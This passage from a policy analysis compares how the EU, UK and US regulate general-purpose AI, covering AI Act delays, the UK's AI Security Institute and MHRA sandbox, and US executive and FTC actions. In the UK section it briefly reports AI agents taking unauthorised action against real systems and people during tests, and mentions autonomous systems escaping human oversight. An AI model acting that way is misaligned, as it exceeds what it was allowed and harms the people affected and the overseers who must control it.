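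The arrangement for the chatbot is easier to defend. A fault in the chatbot may come from either the model or the software around it, and the AI Office, which already examines the model, can examine both. A small company that puts its own name on a chatbot built with another company's model will instead deal with a national authority, which may have to ask the AI Office for information about the model.

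None of this deals directly with updates, and the July amendments don't require the AI Office to tell the device authority when a supplier changes its model. The EU has assigned responsibility for the model and for the product fairly clearly, but the connection between them still depends mostly on private agreements.

### Is the delay evidence against horizontal rules?

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products under Annex I. The July regulation postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to missing standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for assessment.

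The delay seems at first to support critics of horizontal rules. The same few articles on accuracy and human oversight have to work for AI in toys, lifts and lending. Companies can't apply them confidently until someone turns them into tests, and writing tests for so many products is probably harder than writing them for a single kind. A sector regulator could have started with the problems it knew best.

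But sector rules have had similar trouble. The EU adopted its current medical device law in 2017, and has since given makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to comply. One of the main reasons was the limited capacity of notified bodies. The AI requirements in machinery law have the same August 2028 deadline as those for medical devices, so moving machinery to Section B didn't make its requirements apply any sooner.

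The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are horizontal too, and they began on time in August 2025. Providers could rely on a code of practice while they waited for a standard. These rules were easier to start because they apply to fewer companies and don't depend on hundreds of assessors across the EU. The delay to the Act's broad product requirements is therefore good evidence that such requirements need standards, assessors and working authorities before they can take effect, but much weaker evidence that sector-by-sector rules would have been ready sooner.

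Existing sector law reduces the harm from the delay more in some sectors than in others. The triage assistant still needs a notified body's approval under device law before it can be sold. The loan desk tool is subject to data protection and consumer credit law, but no independent body has to test it before the bank starts using it. People affected by credit scoring or automated hiring therefore lose more from the delay than patients do.

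It is also unclear when the high-risk rules start to apply to the triage assistant. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage separately among its high-risk uses, which would mean December 2027, but the assistant is also a medical device, which would mean August 2028. The July regulation specifies that the maker of such a system should follow the device law's assessment procedure, but not which date applies.

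Products already on sale when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the maker can go on selling new units of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case. A locked device sold to other customers could remain exempt for as long as it stays on the market. Replacing the general-purpose model inside a triage assistant would very probably count as a significant change and end the exemption. A maker that wants to avoid the duties therefore has a reason to delay updates, even those that would make its product safer.

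## How do the UK and the US fare with sector regulators in the lead?

The UK and the US have no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In both countries, regulators of medicine, finance and other fields apply existing law to AI products, and no national law requires a developer to show that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it. Both governments took steps in 2026 that concern developers directly, but most of these are voluntary or depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

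### The UK's five principles

In March 2023, the Conservative government published a white paper that rejected a general AI law. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance for people to challenge harmful decisions. The principles gave regulators no new powers, and ministers put off a proposal to legally require regulators to take account of them.

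In the running example, the financial regulator could ask whether the bank's loan desk tool treats customers fairly, because it already supervises the bank. The medical device regulator could ask whether the triage assistant is safe. Neither gained any power over the supplier of the model. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, so that whoever trains a model is responsible for its basic safety and whoever deploys it for the risks of that use. By that standard, the British approach covers deployers much better than it covers those who train the models.

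Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and repeated the plan in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme. The promise remains unfulfilled. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

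Part of the reason seems to be disagreement within government. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Some members of the House of Lords had already called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

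### What the AI Security Institute can require

The AI Security Institute runs some of the world's most demanding tests of models' hacking ability, but it has no legal power over developers, who let it test their models voluntarily. A developer can refuse access, grant it too late to be useful, or release a model that the institute considers dangerous.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Nobody has defined which harms or levels of risk are unacceptable. The government has no statutory right to examine a model, no power to halt its release and no system of mandatory incident reporting. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release or have anyone check their claims. The committee also found weak controls on models that companies use internally, and on open-weight models, whose release can't be reversed.

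Incident reporting in the UK depends largely on goodwill. In July 2026, the institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. The only working British provision on reporting that they found in their survey is a non-binding template. It includes a question about whether a company has reporting procedures but doesn't require the company to report anything.

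One advantage of voluntary access is that a company may show more to a research body that can't punish it. The committee credits the institute's success so far to cooperation and its skilled staff, and wants to protect both. One way to do so would be to give the institute a right of access but leave decisions about sales to a separate regulator. The UK's current position is not unusual. Schwab and colleagues count eleven jurisdictions with a safety institute or similar body, and none of the institutes they name has enforcement powers.

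New powers would also have limits, because most of the leading developers are in the US and China. The UK could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. It couldn't stop a foreign company from training the model, or easily stop people in the UK from downloading an open one.

### A cyber security bill that may reach developers

The UK government's most concrete step towards binding rules concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using the bill to deal with reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. They would also consider the risk that autonomous systems escape human oversight.

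A week later, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a comment piece critical of the plan, describes it as much broader. In Smith's account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company or a data centre relied on a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier. Both descriptions may be fair, since how much a broad power does depends on the rules that ministers later make under it.

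The mechanism resembles the one financial regulators use for critical technology suppliers and has a similar weakness. A cyber security law could probably address a model that hackers can manipulate or that attacks a hospital's network, but not one that gives poor triage advice.

Smith worries that regulation will delay British access to new models, and cites the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures are weak evidence against rules on models. The UK had no such rules, so its 7% must have other causes, perhaps data protection law or commercial choices. The EU's approach could explain at most the other 4 percentage points, and other EU laws could explain those too.

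### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) shows what a British sector regulator can do with its existing powers. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which makers try out products under supervision and work out with the agency what evidence they should provide. Taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale.

The agency chose five products for the first round, all of which raise questions that ordinary device tests handle badly.

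| Product | What it does | Why it is hard to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Lenus Stratify | Predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to become seriously ill | Doctors may not know why it flagged a patient |
| Philips's radiology reporting software | Drafts the concluding summary of a radiologist's report | Two good summaries of one scan can differ |
| SmartGuideline | Answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines | A language model may invent a recommendation |
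| OncoFlow | Helps clinicians plan cancer care | One plan contains many decisions |
| Newton's Tree's monitoring service | Watches how other AI tools perform in hospitals | Somebody must decide how large a change matters |

The last product addresses gradual loss of accuracy, which adverse event databases miss. Haris Shuaib, who runs Newton's Tree, says the company monitors AI in NHS hospitals every day and has found that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Shuaib sells monitoring, so he has an interest in saying this, but the research on drift and retraining supports his claim.

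A sandbox suits products like these because the agency can learn what to ask before it writes general rules. But its results may not apply widely, because five volunteers who have the regulator's close attention are a poor guide to how an ordinary company will behave. The FDA's experiment with precertifying companies had the same problem.

### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework, but gave it no legal powers. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), and 73% of respondents thought the current framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls often want change, so that figure doesn't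 measure opinion across the health service. The Commission also drew on polling, workshops and meetings, and heard from more than 12,000 people in total.

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the main recommendation to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new product would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once it was shown to work safely. The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's life, a public source of safety information that patients can search, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

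HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that early use would take place in hospitals that can show they are ready for it. Contracts between makers and hospitals would specify who controls which risks, so that frontline staff aren't left with all the responsibility after installation. The MHRA would be able to fine makers that break the law.

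The Commission also said that current rules don't easily allow makers to keep their models up to date, and that it will become harder to identify and check changes before a product goes on sale. It wants the MHRA to provide a clear way of authorising changes in advance. The agency had published joint principles with the FDA and Health Canada three years earlier for plans that set out such changes, but putting them into practice has evidently been harder than agreeing on them.

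For the triage assistant, staged authorisation looks more promising than a change plan alone. A few well-prepared hospitals could use the assistant while doctors reviewed every case, and its maker could collect evidence that tests before sale would not provide. If the supplier then replaced the underlying model, the assistant should probably return to the first stage, because the evidence would describe the old model. That would be safer than assuming the two models were equivalent, but if the supplier updated its model several times a year, the assistant could remain under full supervision permanently.

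Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which is the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

British device law does not require an outside check of every medical AI product. Makers classify many as Class I, the lowest risk class, and register them without one. The Commission thought that some of these needed more oversight before use. Other products do not count as devices at all. HTN reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, these include some tools that only transcribe and summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. If such a tool dropped the word "no" from "no chest pain", the patient's record would be wrong, and the main safeguard would be a busy doctor noticing the error.

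The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare had to consider general-purpose AI. In December 2025 it discussed AI sold directly to consumers, according to its *Summary minutes*. In February it reviewed three policy reports on frontier models and their safety, and planned a session on AI agents (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026). But a health regulator can do little about a model's basic properties. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues that hospitals need to ask both whether a model is safe and whether their own staff are using it safely for a particular purpose. The MHRA is equipped for the second question but would need help from a body like the AI Security Institute with the first.

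The recommendations don't bind anyone. The government and the MHRA promised to consider them and respond formally.

### The US order against state laws

No federal statute in the US specifically covers general-purpose models. The FDA can act when a company sells a medical device that uses a model, and a bank supervisor can act when a bank uses a model in lending. The binding rules written for developers of frontier models come from states, mainly California and New York.

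In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. It directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. States that kept these laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework, which would still let states legislate on some matters, such as child safety.

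An executive order can direct federal agencies, but overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and California's SB 53 took effect in January as planned. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from writing bills, but nobody can count how many.

There are good arguments for one national law, since fifty different definitions of a frontier model would be expensive to follow without making anyone safer. But the order did not create one, so if the task force succeeded in court before Congress acted, developers would be left with no binding duties of this kind in the US.

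### The White House accord

The administration has since obtained voluntary commitments from developers, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

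This is horizontal oversight in substance, because a safety team and an auditor cover everything a company develops, whatever field its customers work in. It resembles the company-level approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. An auditor could examine what no sector regulator sees, such as how a lab contains its models during tests.

However, minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until the standards exist, auditors can check whether companies keep their own promises, but not whether those promises are good enough.

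The accord also doesn't cover companies that didn't sign it, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Any of the six signatories that found the commitments too costly could drop them without breaking any law on AI.

### Consumer protection as a rule for developers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has legal power over AI developers because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most of the economy. Congress didn't create this power with AI in mind. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

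The FTC first used this position to gather information. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to answer questions about how the chatbots affect children, as the law firm Akin (2025) reported. Such orders let the agency study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing.

The current inquiry is more serious. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding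 AI safety probe*, October 2026).

This power applies to a company's conduct towards consumers, so the FTC doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot is a medical device or a model is a frontier model. The power could also give voluntary promises some legal force. A company that told the public it had an independent safety auditor when it had none might face a deception case. If the FTC won or settled, it could order the company to run a safety programme and undergo regular outside assessments for years.

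But the FTC can use this power mostly after something has gone wrong. It can't require a developer to submit a model for approval, and it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. The deception rule may also discourage companies from making promises, since the FTC can act against them for breaking one. The unfairness test concerns injury to consumers, so it applies more readily to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice than to a model that helps a foreign government break into a power station.

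### Do other sector-led countries add horizontal rules?

The UK and the US have both added horizontal elements. The survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues, which includes the UK but not the US, helps show whether this is common.

Five researchers searched official sources from 8 June to 30 July 2026. They included a law, guideline, strategy or bill if it defined general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such models. They recorded each text's provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or systems, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

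Of the 101 instruments identified, 25 govern a single sector, and these contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Financial services have the most, with 21 provisions, followed by digital services with 17. Health has only eight, all from Singapore.

Ten jurisdictions, including the EU, have no sectoral instruments of this kind, and not all of them have strong horizontal regimes. Chile and Nigeria have one unpassed bill each, and South Africa has nothing that met the test. Judging by the coverage that Schwab and colleagues list for each, the other ten all have at least one horizontal instrument as well as sectoral ones, so no jurisdiction in the survey relies only on sectoral instruments to govern general-purpose AI.

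The horizontal part is often weak, however. Four countries show how little the number of documents reveals about legal force.

| | Instruments | Provisions | Binding provisions | Where the binding provisions are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 16 | 44 | 12 | Online safety and criminal law |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 | Rules for internet intermediaries |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 | – |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 | Horizontal AI law and its decree |

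None of the UK's twelve binding provisions places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Australia follows the same pattern, with binding rules only in sectoral law among its 45 provisions. Outside the EU, only South Korea has passed binding, economy-wide risk-assessment duties that apply to model developers.

Sectoral instruments rarely apply to the model itself either. Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions call for evaluating it. Three are from Singapore and one is from the UK's competition authority, and none of the four is enforceable.

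Sector regulators can still be effective without a new statute. All five financial instruments in the survey are guidance or similar soft law, yet Schwab and colleagues classify 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable in practice. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance is likely to be questioned about it at the next inspection. The UK instrument in the survey is a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience, in which financial supervisors respond to a danger that comes from models in general. The guidance tells banks how to protect themselves but doesn't require anything of the developer.

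The survey describes one moment, so it can't show that countries have been moving towards horizontal rules, only that half of the twenty have both horizontal and sectoral ones. Its selection rule favours horizontal texts because it leaves out ordinary sectoral law, including the MHRA's core powers. The survey also excludes defence and national security, court rulings and most voluntary commitments by companies, and it ended before the UK tabled its cyber amendment.

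The counts can also mislead, because each section of a text usually produces one record, so a long guideline can produce more records than a short statute with more legal force. Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, partly to match the languages the team could read, and warn against generalising from them. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete.

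Finally, guidance can be binding in practice even when it isn't in law. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there treat ministry guidance as an instruction and enforce it on one another through bidding and procurement. British regulators may get similar compliance from hospitals and banks that depend on their approval. Developers don't depend on the AI Security Institute in this way, because they need neither a licence nor its consent to sell a model in the UK.
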